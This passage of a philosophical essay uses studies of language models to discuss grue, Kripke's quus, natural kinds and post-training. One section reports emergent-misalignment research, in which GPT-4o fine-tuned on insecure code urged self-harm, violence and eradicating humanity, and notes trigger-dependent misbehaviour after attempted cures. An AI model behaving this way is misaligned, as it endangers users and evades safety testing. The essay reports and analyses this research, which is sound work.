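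The network isn't free of human influence either. Ruoss and colleagues, who built it, trained it on positions from games that people had played online, with moves scored by a chess program. AlphaZero would be a cleaner case because it learned only from games against itself. Lomasov and colleagues mention earlier work on concepts in AlphaZero that people can interpret, but they didn't test AlphaZero themselves.

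Colour words are a second case. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had two networks play a game in which they had to communicate about colour chips using words they invented. The words became efficient in the way human colour words are, conveying about as much as possible for such a simple vocabulary. Chaabouni and colleagues trace this efficiency to the use of separate words, because the networks' systems became more complex and less efficient when they could send continuous signals instead.

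These networks learned no human language, so they can't have copied human colour words. But they received the colours as CIELAB coordinates, which are designed to reflect how similar colours look to people. Any efficient way of dividing that space will group colours that people find similar. The experiment shows that human-like categories can follow from human-like similarity plus a need to communicate, but it can't show where the similarity comes from. Repeating it with coordinates based on bee vision could test this. If the networks still separated red from orange where people do, something other than human eyes would be responsible.

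A later study, *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024), suggests that the human outcome is less inevitable, even when human distances are supplied. It combined the need to communicate with *iterated learning*, in which each generation of networks learns its words from the one before. Together they produced naming systems that were both efficient and similar to human ones, but neither did so alone.

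No one seems to have tested a learner with different senses, different goals and data that people had no part in choosing. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the search for convergence to models that predict the results of actions. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to start moving away from ours in such systems. But if the models learn from simulations designed by people, people would still have chosen what the data contains, as they do with photographs.

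### What each answer would mean for naturalness

If the likeness is entirely copied from people, it gives no support to mind-independent naturalness. It wouldn't count against it either, because people might have got their groupings from the world. A model's preference for green over grue would be another result of what Goodman called entrenchment. We should also expect the likeness to be least reliable where people have written little, as seems to be the case for movements of the body.

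If very different learners converged without human data, Lewis's view would gain real support, because the most obvious thing they would have in common is the structure of the world. But they might also share built-in preferences. Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because networks prefer simple solutions, though what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, and a network's design supplies its vocabulary. Learners with the same built-in preferences could agree about everything and all be wrong. If they all preferred green to grue, for example, that would show only that they share a preference, since all their data comes from before t.

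Strong learners might also converge on groupings that differ from people's. This would count against the idea that human groupings are natural, but not against the idea that some groupings are natural independently of any mind. Lewis never claimed that people had found all the natural properties, and Quine expected science to replace our innate sense of similarity with a better one. If the learners' groupings also led to better predictions than ours, they would be better candidates for natural groupings.

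The evidence so far suggests that the answer varies from one grouping to another. Broad categories of object appear in models trained on images as well as in those trained on text, so they probably owe much to the world, or at least to the part of it that people photograph. The Russian boundary between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) is almost certainly copied from people. Colour similarity is somewhere in between, because it depends on having human-like eyes, but quite different learners find it when given data from such eyes or from people who have them. It is therefore natural relative to a class of learners, which is a broader notion than naturalness relative to humans but much narrower than what Lewis had in mind.

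## Do models extend words and rules to new cases as people do?

A model that agrees with people about which colours or birds are alike may still differ from them in projection, which is the step from known cases to new ones. Researchers therefore need to test projection directly, using a rule whose correct extension nobody disputes and test cases outside the model's training data. Addition, which is also Kripke's example, meets both conditions.

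### Sums with longer numbers

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a model's training data as the finite record of use in Kripke's puzzle. A model that does well on sums like those it trained on might have learned addition, or something that agrees with addition only over that range. They therefore tested models on numbers slightly longer than any in the training examples.

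They *fine-tuned* six fairly small models, which means they trained the existing models further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were 50,000 sums in the form "372 + 158 =", with numbers up to a fixed length. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Sums right within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
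| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Lucie-7B gets nearly all its sums right when the numbers have up to 30 digits, but only about one in seven when they have 31 or 32. A caption in the paper describes all the models as almost perfectly accurate on numbers of the lengths they were trained on, but that is true of only three of the six here. We learn little from GPT-2's failure on seven-digit numbers, because it had hardly learned to add six-digit ones.

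### A different rule, or a failure to carry out the right one?

A person who means addition can still get a long sum wrong by losing track of a column, and we don't conclude that they meant quus. The models' errors could be defended in the same way. Barman and colleagues reply that limits of memory or precision should make accuracy decline gradually, whereas the models' accuracy drops abruptly.

The scoring exaggerates Lucie's sudden drop in accuracy. If errors in different digits were independent, Lucie's accuracy on each digit would only have to fall from about 99.9% to about 94% to produce that drop, but Llama's would have to fall to about 66% to produce its own. A lack of capacity also does not easily explain where the drops occur, because each model starts failing just where its training examples stopped: Llama fails beyond 15 digits, Qwen beyond 20, and Lucie mostly fails beyond 30.

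Another of their results suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading the numbers. They retrained Qwen3-0.6B with an extra signal that marks each digit's column but gives no information about carrying. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 34% on numbers three or four digits too long, and reached 73% on numbers one or two digits too long. A model that can't tell which digits belong together will fail at any rule for combining them. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test both representing the number and applying the rule, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

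There is no sign of quus either. Someone who meant quus would answer 5 to every sum beyond the limit. Accuracy scores don't record which wrong answers the models gave, but unless those answers follow some pattern, it is more natural to say that the models have no rule for longer numbers than that they have a deviant one. On Lewis's view, a speaker has to do something positive to mean quus, and scattered errors wouldn't be enough.

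### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues used 214 pairs of school-level word problems to separate knowing a rule from carrying it out. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, reserves 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. Both problems have the structure (a − b − c) × d.

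Each model solved the second problem directly, wrote a formula for the first problem using letters that the researchers supplied, and then applied its own formula to the numbers from the second problem. The researchers tested ten open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. They turned off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, so the scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

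Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equal at solving the second problem directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to form and apply a formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference that their direct answers did not reveal.

The researchers then made the numbers in the second problem much larger, with up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score for applying its formula fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although Llama still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly. Of the 191 problems where Qwen3-32B had the right formula, it answered 181 correctly with ordinary numbers and 90 with the large ones. Qwen3-32B did about as well (45.3%) when the researchers gave it the large values and asked for the answer without using its formula.

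This supports the view that the models fail at execution. They write the correct formula in the notation people use, but get the long multiplication wrong. People would make mistakes in multiplying 13-digit numbers too, though Barman and colleagues didn't test any people, so we can't compare the error rates.

A further experiment fits this view less well. The researchers gave models a procedure for addition: add the last two digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the digits used, and repeat. The models had to show every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its working was correct for only 24 of them. Across all lengths tested, it gave 594 correct answers, but only 28 matched the total its working produced. For 55,900 + 40,560, the working ended at 100,000, but the model then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

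If the model had been following the procedure and making mistakes, those mistakes would have made its answers wrong. It evidently got the answers some other way. Barman and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics rather than one general method. Still, a pupil told to use an unfamiliar method may do the sum the old way and make up the working, and we wouldn't say that this pupil doesn't mean addition by "+".

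### Does the sceptic's argument apply to people too?

Kripke's sceptic argues that no finite set of sums shows that a person or a model means addition, so if the argument counts against models, it should count equally against people. Barman and colleagues reply with Kripke's own solution, that an answer is correct because it survives correction by a community. Human speakers are subject to that correction all the time, while a model taking a test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments.

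Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when people exchange words with a language model, all the norms that make an answer right or wrong lie on the human side, and that a more capable model wouldn't change this. His criterion is whether a speaker has a position in a practice where others can challenge them and hold them to what they said. He adds that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has such a position.

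That last claim means that no experiment described here can test his view, and it also limits what the view can tell us about projection. Even if he is right that a model never commits itself to anything by writing "125", we would still want to know whether it goes on to add 31-digit numbers as people do, and we can find out without first answering the sceptic.

The evidence is more favourable to the models for rules closer to everyday thought. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments that gave language models an existing psychology task in which people work out rules built from logical concepts. The models fitted human behaviour at least as well as rival accounts of how people learn such rules. The experiments test projection fairly directly, over the range of cases that people find manageable.

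### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning can also show which things a model treats as the same kind of thing. The training examples always fit several lessons, some narrow and some broad, and the model's behaviour afterwards shows which it learned.

The best-known case comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

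The rate depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect didn't appear in two control experiments, one where the training code was secure and one where it was insecure but the user wanted it for teaching.

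One reading is that the model groups insecure code with malice, as a person might. If you discovered that a programmer had secretly added security holes to the work of people who trusted them, you would expect other betrayals. The teaching control supports this reading, because the code there is also insecure but nobody is betrayed. Schreiber and Goldstein's repetition of the experiment with GPT-4o also supports it, since the largest increase was in deception (23 percentage points, compared with 13 on their general test). They suggest that the model may treat undisclosed flaws as a kind of deceit.

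Evidence also suggests that the grouping comes from human text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. Strengthening one of these made GPT-4o misbehave more effectively than strengthening any other. In the text that GPT-4o originally trained on, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features in four open models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

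Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, connect the effect to how models organise what they have learned. They recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. This worked even when the activity came from the base model. So how the fine-tuning spreads to other questions depends partly on structure the model already has.

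### Would a person spread it so far?

The other reading is that the model extends the lesson further than any person would. Soligo writes that models generalise the concept of misalignment at a higher level than humans would expect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this effect in a pre-registered survey. Some much more innocent training data has a similar effect, and Domingues and colleagues list scatological answers, aesthetic preferences and tricks for getting a high score on harmless tasks as examples.

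Which of the two readings fits better depends partly on which person we compare the model with. Someone who learns to write insecure code doesn't start recommending violence. But a base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of authors, so it treats a set of examples as evidence about which kind of author is writing. It is therefore more like a reader who sees the code and guesses what else its author would say. The experts in the survey had a different task, predicting the result of a training procedure.

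Even on that comparison, the model generalizes too far. Insecure code is common, and most of it comes from careless or hurried programmers. After thousands of examples, a reader might suspect the author of dishonesty, but hardly of wanting to exterminate humanity. That leap makes more sense in fiction, where a villain is often bad in every way. Some of what Vetter and colleagues found was fiction about villains. If the model learned the link from such fiction, it did get its grouping from people, but from how they tell stories rather than how they judge programmers. None of these studies tested this by showing people the same training examples and asking them to predict how the code's author would answer the same questions.

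*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training and lets the old bad behaviour return, rather than teaching the model a new grouping. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better behaved got worse by more, as erosion would lead us to expect. But erosion alone doesn't explain why the same kind of code did no such damage when the user wanted it for teaching, or why training a model to write bad code should weaken its objection to violence. Bad code and violence must be connected somehow inside the model, and the erosion account makes it more likely that post-training, not human text, created the connection.

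### How common is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models, scoring their completions of neutral sentences. A DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters.

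Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data that other researchers had used to produce the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, the rate has risen by 0.45 out of a possible 0.9, so the shift is 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, the shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Fine-tuning on the insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight original questions, although it did increase discrimination (0.18). None of these models has more than about 70 billion parameters, so this fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about size, though size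 made no clear difference among the eight.

The two newest models were the least affected. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because its unusual design left much of the network untouched by the fine-tuning method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data and disappeared when the lengths were matched. Emergent misalignment therefore shows how some models generalize in some conditions, and shouldn't be taken to show how language models in general separate malicious behavior from other behavior.

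### The nearest thing to a grue test

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research post, describes models that learned only the narrow lesson. They gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on everything else. For this, the researchers had to penalise changes to the model's behaviour in other areas. The later conference paper, with nearly the same title, helps explain why some models learn the broad lesson instead. It found that the broad solution is measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

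Like quus, the rule "Give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" joins two rules at a boundary. These models, like people, tend to favor a rule without the join. But people wouldn't find the medical rule strange, because we know plenty of people who are hopeless about medicine and sensible about money. So the models seem to favor simple rules, as people do, but to differ from people in which rules count as simple. Goodman's argument about vocabulary would lead us to expect this.

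Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate this a little. They saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the narrow task, writing insecure code, before any broader misalignment was detectable. Perhaps the preference for the broad rule becomes visible only once a model has little left to learn about the narrow task.

None of this tests grue itself. Buckner used grue to interpret image-recognition results, but in a philosophical argument rather than an experiment. Direct tests of grue-like categories in language models are hard to find, and there may not be any. The word "grue" wouldn't suit such a test, because models are trained on text that includes philosophical discussions of it. An experimenter could instead teach a model an invented word with examples that fit both an ordinary category and a gerrymandered one, then add examples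 that fit only the gerrymandered one and count how many the model needs before it switches to that category. People could do the same task.

According to Domingues and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some attempted cures for emergent misalignment leave models that pass the usual tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. "Behave well unless the trigger is present" is a grue-like rule, so models can evidently learn such rules when training pushes them that way. This comes close to the missing experiment, which would measure what models do by default when the examples don't settle which rule to follow.

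### Can a model share our meanings without sharing our similarities?

Some philosophers would say that none of this matters for meaning. *Externalists* hold that what a word refers to depends on how its speakers are connected to the world and to one another, not on what each speaker can recognise. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. If the same is true of language models, a model could have a similarity structure very unlike ours and still mean green by "green".

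In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words a model receives have *natural histories*, chains of use that lead back to the things the words stand for. This is their reply to the objection that a model's words can't refer because it receives only strings of symbols, and reference can't come from the form of symbols alone.

One of their examples is Luke, who reads a single sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. He has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name traces back to Peano. Another example is Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Even before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, "water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ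 on Twin Earth. The speakers' beliefs are the same, so the difference must come from the history of the word. A model trained on our text uses our words, which carry their history with them, and on this view that may be enough for the model's words to refer.

Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that this history doesn't settle what a word refers to, even for people. It explains why our "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, since there was never any XYZ here, but it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen. Oxygen was present whenever anyone used the word for water, so it has the same place in the word's history. Ostertag adds that ordinary speakers' deference to chemists doesn't settle the reference either, because chemists themselves use "water" for different things in different experiments.

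He also points out that Kripke's own account of names requires both a chain of use and that each new speaker intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that it is an open question whether language models have intentions like that. Ostertag agrees that if models have them, or if reference doesn't need them, nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring.

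His objection has the same structure as the grue problem, since every emerald in the history of the word "green" was also grue. In both cases, something besides history has to favour one candidate. For water and oxygen, it could be how speakers would handle new cases, since nobody would call a tank of pure oxygen water. For green and grue, it could be naturalness, as Lewis thought. Appealing to how speakers would handle new cases relies on projection again, at least for the community as a whole if not for each speaker.

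GPT-4 called far more colour chips "turquoise" than people did. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, an externalist can say that GPT-4's word "turquoise" means the same as ours and that it misapplied the word to many of those chips. But neither their argument nor Ostertag's reply would have let anyone predict those mistakes. Similarly, even if a model fine-tuned on insecure code meant exactly what we do by "harmful", we would still have to test it to find out what it would do.

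## Does the likeness survive post-training and reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning on insecure code changed how some models behaved on subjects unrelated to code. Commercial chatbots go through far more post-training than that, which could strengthen, weaken or otherwise change any human standard of similarity that the base model learned from text. Two large studies have compared base models with post-trained ones, and their results seem opposite at first.

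### Two studies that seem to conflict

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects, from badgers to taxis. Each question named three objects and asked which of the second and third was more similar to the first. Every model answered 35,000 of these. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map with 30 dimensions, which puts two objects close together if the model often chose them as similar. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the map to fit a human one, based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, and calculated

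R² = 1 − (squared distances left between matching points) / (squared spread of the human map).

A perfect match scores 1. The best model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.492, and the worst scored 0.025.

The models differed in size, design and amount of training, so Studdiford and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributes when the others are held constant. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of human-likeness, with a coefficient (β) of 0.13. Most models had human-likeness scores between 0.1 and 0.45. On a second set of 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", the coefficient for instruction tuning was 0.235.

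Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a different method to reach the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments in which 208,021 people gave nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the person saw and every response they gave. In one experiment, people pressed E if a string of letters was an English word, such as "bloodshed", and R if it wasn't, such as "bunkpunk".

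A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to what the person did. Its score is −ln of that probability, the same loss that base models are trained to reduce. The person in the published example pressed R for "seaplane", so a model that puts nearly all its probability on the key for "word" gets a very bad score on that response.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measured the gap by Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by how much the scores vary. The average gaps were small: 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for adding vision. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random score from the reasoning model is worse than a random score from the base model about 54% of the time.

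The gap has grown, though. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, which may explain some of the growth without the assistants having become worse.

### Asking a base model a question

Part of the conflict comes from how Studdiford and colleagues asked their questions. They gave no answered examples before each question. Instruction-tuned models have been trained on such requests, but a base model might well continue a quiz question with another quiz question. The researchers added "Answer:" for base models, which helps, but a base model's answers may still depend more on the format than on the objects. Such answers make the similarity map built from them less accurate.

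The scores of individual models suggest that this happened a lot.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 0.294 | 0.446 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |

The instruction-tuned versions all score about the same, while the base versions vary enormously, and neither larger nor newer ones reliably score higher. The largest Gemma 3 base model does no better than one a seventh of its size, and much worse than the older Gemma 2. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scores about a third as much as its predecessor. It is more likely that the newer base models handled the bare questions badly than that they had a much poorer grasp of concepts such as lions and banjos. Instruction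 tuning would have had to repair that deficit, which is hard to believe because it uses far less text than pretraining.

Two other results support this. Human-likeness correlated at .68 with scores on an instruction-following test, though it correlated slightly more strongly with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. fastText also matched people notably well in this study, and misread questions can't lower its score because it only supplies distances between words. But when Xu, Zhang and colleagues took embeddings directly from a base model, without asking it to compare anything, the embeddings predicted human choices better than fastText did.

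Instruction tuning may also have changed the answers. Studdiford and colleagues noticed that it moves objects of the same category closer together on the map and pushes different categories apart. The 128 objects come from categories as different as animals, food and furniture, so sharper categories could raise R² without improving the order of similarity within each one, such as whether a puffin is more like an owl or a parrot.

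Binz and colleagues avoided the problem with bare questions by giving the models transcripts of whole sessions, so a base model soon had examples of what a response looks like. This could have put the assistants at a disadvantage, since they are trained for conversations rather than transcripts. But when the researchers put the transcripts into each assistant's usual chat format, the predictions got worse.

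### Average answers and individual answers

The two studies also measure different things. Suppose that 70% of people say a robin is more like a penguin than a bat, and 30% say the opposite. Model A gives "penguin" a probability of 0.7, and model B gives it 0.99. On a map built from many such choices, both models put the robin nearer the penguin, as most people do. But when they have to predict individual people, their average losses are

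A: −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61

B: −(0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01) = 1.39.

Model B does much worse because it assigns very little probability to "bat", which some people say. If post-training makes models' predictions more certain, it could worsen the score that Binz and colleagues used while barely changing the average similarity structure.

Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation. If post-training only made a model more certain, its most probable answer to each question would stay the same and would match people's responses as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that, on the experiments with a fixed set of options, the most probable answers of post-trained models matched people's responses less often, so post-training also changed some of those answers.

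The largest losses were in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for each. Base models learn from text to reproduce human shortcuts and mistakes in reasoning, and training for correct answers removes them. Psycholinguistic tasks are close to what base models already learn to do, so the models have more likeness to people to lose when they are trained for another purpose.

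None of this shows that post-training makes models' similarity judgments in particular less humanlike. Some of the psycholinguistic experiments asked people how similar words are in meaning, but others asked whether strings were words or sentences were grammatical, and Binz and colleagues report the results only by domain. The similarity experiments could largely settle the question if someone gave base and post-trained models the same similarity questions, after a page of answered examples, and scored both the average structure and the individual answers.

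For now, the two results are compatible. Instruction tuning makes it easier to elicit the broad human pattern of object similarity by asking a model, while the usual post-training makes a model slightly worse at predicting what a particular person will do. Neither study examined the models' embeddings, so both results are about the models' answers and predictions, not how their processing is organised.

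Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that researchers had fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of psychology experiments. On tasks that weren't in its training, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the usual loss from post-training. Assistants are trained to give good answers, which people often don't give, whereas Centaur was trained to predict what people do.

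### Less variety among simulated people

A community's standard of similarity includes how its members differ. Nearly everyone agrees about the colour of a tomato, but people choose many different colours for "optimism". Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether language models reproduce these differences and whether preference training reduces them. In preference training, a model learns to give answers that people or another model prefer.

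The researchers compared five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each. They simulated groups of people, in some cases by describing a person (race, gender, home town, age and job) at the start of the prompt, and in others by adding an unrelated sentence or raising the randomness of the output. Each simulated person chose a colour twice for each of 199 words. If people have different associations with a word, two answers from one person should be closer together than answers from two different people. The measure of variety is the average, over the group, of

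|difference within a person − difference between people| / √2,

with differences measured in CIELAB. It is close to 0 if everyone draws on the same associations, and real people score 15.82.

All the models scored well below that. Preference training lowered the score by about another 0.5, a statistically clear drop but small compared with the existing gap. For abstract words, the models tended to choose a few colours that common phrases suggest, such as green for "jealousy".

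The second test used similarity questions like those in Studdiford and colleagues' study, about ten animals and ten American politicians. From the answers of each group of real or simulated people, a statistical model estimated the probability that the group has more than one concept of, say, a finch. This probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians among real people. Preference training lowered it by about 0.08 among simulated people, and most language models showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements looked like noise rather than the distinct points of view found among real people.

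Four of the five comparisons used models that had already been through instruction tuning or similar training, so they show only what preference training adds. The fifth was meant to compare Meta's Llama 2 base model with its chat version, but the base model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both tests. The study therefore doesn't show how varied base models are, though it is another example of how badly a base model can do on a questionnaire.

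Describing a person in the prompt increased variety less than adding unrelated text did. Binz and colleagues found something similar with much more data: telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and questionnaire scores had almost no effect on its predictions of that participant's responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

### What a reward does to a grouping

Reinforcement learning could preserve the inherited standard of similarity or replace it, and a formula shows what this depends on. To stop a model from changing too much as it learns to earn rewards, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They then train the model to maximise

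average reward − β × KL,

where KL = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the new probability. KL (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the β in the regression.)

At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β, where r(y) is the reward for y. This rate must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) gives

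new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose a model sorts some objects the human way with probability 0.9 and a non-human way with probability 0.1, and the non-human way earns one extra unit of reward.

| β | Old probability × exp(1/β) | New probability of the non-human grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.27 | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.9) = 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 22,026 = 2,203 | 2,203 / (2,203 + 0.9), or more than 0.999 |

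The model still mostly sorts as people do if the penalty is strong, but its starting point has little effect if the penalty is weak. If the two groupings earn the same reward, the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever β is. The formula therefore implies that reinforcement learning preserves human groupings where the reward doesn't depend on them, and erodes them where another grouping earns more and the penalty is weak.

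The formula can also explain how a model loses variety without grouping things in a non-human way. In the earlier example, 70% of people say that a robin is more like a penguin and 30% say it is more like a bat. If a model starts with those probabilities, and raters give "penguin" half a unit more reward because it is the usual answer, then at β = 0.1 the probability of "penguin" rises to 99.7%. The starting probabilities and the raters' preference both come from people, but the model now gives the majority's answer almost every time. This may be part of what Murthy and colleagues and Binz and colleagues observed.

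Some recent methods for training models to reason omit the penalty. The best policy then gives all the probability to the highest-scoring answers, however unlikely they were at first. When a human and a non-human grouping earn the same reward, the objective no longer favours either. The human grouping may still survive, because training starts from a model that is more likely to use it and changes that model in small steps. But if training on something else happens to disturb the grouping, no penalty counteracts the change.

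Even with a penalty, the formula describes an ideal model that can change each answer separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, which is presumably why training on insecure code can change its answers to questions about money. So a reward for correct mathematics could in principle change how a model groups birds.

### Scores after each stage of training

The developers of a few open models have released copies of them saved after each stage of post-training, and Studdiford and colleagues tested some of these copies. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, using a method based on the formula above. The third is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

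| Model | Base | Example answers | Preferences | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | – | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| Instella, 3 billion | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |

(Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1. Studdiford and colleagues' own table of stages lists 0.358 as the Llama base model's score and 0.424 as the score after the last stage. Their full ranking gives the first score to the finished Tulu 3 and the second to Meta's own instruction-tuned model. The labels in the table of stages therefore seem to be wrong, and the figures here follow the ranking.)

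Human-likeness rises through the first two stages, though the same doubt about bare questions applies to the rise from the base models. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made almost no difference to the human-likeness of two of the three models that had it. The formula predicts this, because how similar a model finds a lion and a hyena doesn't affect its score in mathematics.

The smaller OLMo model lost about two thirds of its gain over the base version. Its concepts may have changed, or it may have become worse at giving short answers after practising long solutions. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, and three models are too few to say which result is typical.

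Studdiford and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, as a rough upper limit. Several open models with lower scores on standard tests matched human similarity judgments better. OpenAI hasn't released the base model, so we can't tell whether post-training made GPT-5.4 match people less closely or whether it never matched them more closely. Either way, a model can become much more capable without its similarity judgments becoming more human.

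### Words that only have to work

Language is most likely to drift when the reward depends on what the words achieve and not on whether people would use them that way. In an early example from 2017, researchers at Facebook trained software agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned from human conversations. When two of them then bargained with each other under reinforcement learning, their messages drifted away from ordinary English, because only the final deal earned a reward. To limit the drift, the researchers held one agent fixed and mixed in more training on the human conversations, which had much the same purpose as the penalty in the formula.

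Agents that learn with almost no human text don't start with human usage that further training could change. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained two agents that could exchange only seven different signals. Each agent had information about its own state but needed information about its partner's, and they developed a code for sharing it. The task didn't require the code to make sense to people, so working out what a signal means takes statistics and experiments on the agents. Wu and Xiao wanted to know whether agents would come to refer to themselves without learning to from people, so they ruled out language models, which would already have learned the word "I" from human text.

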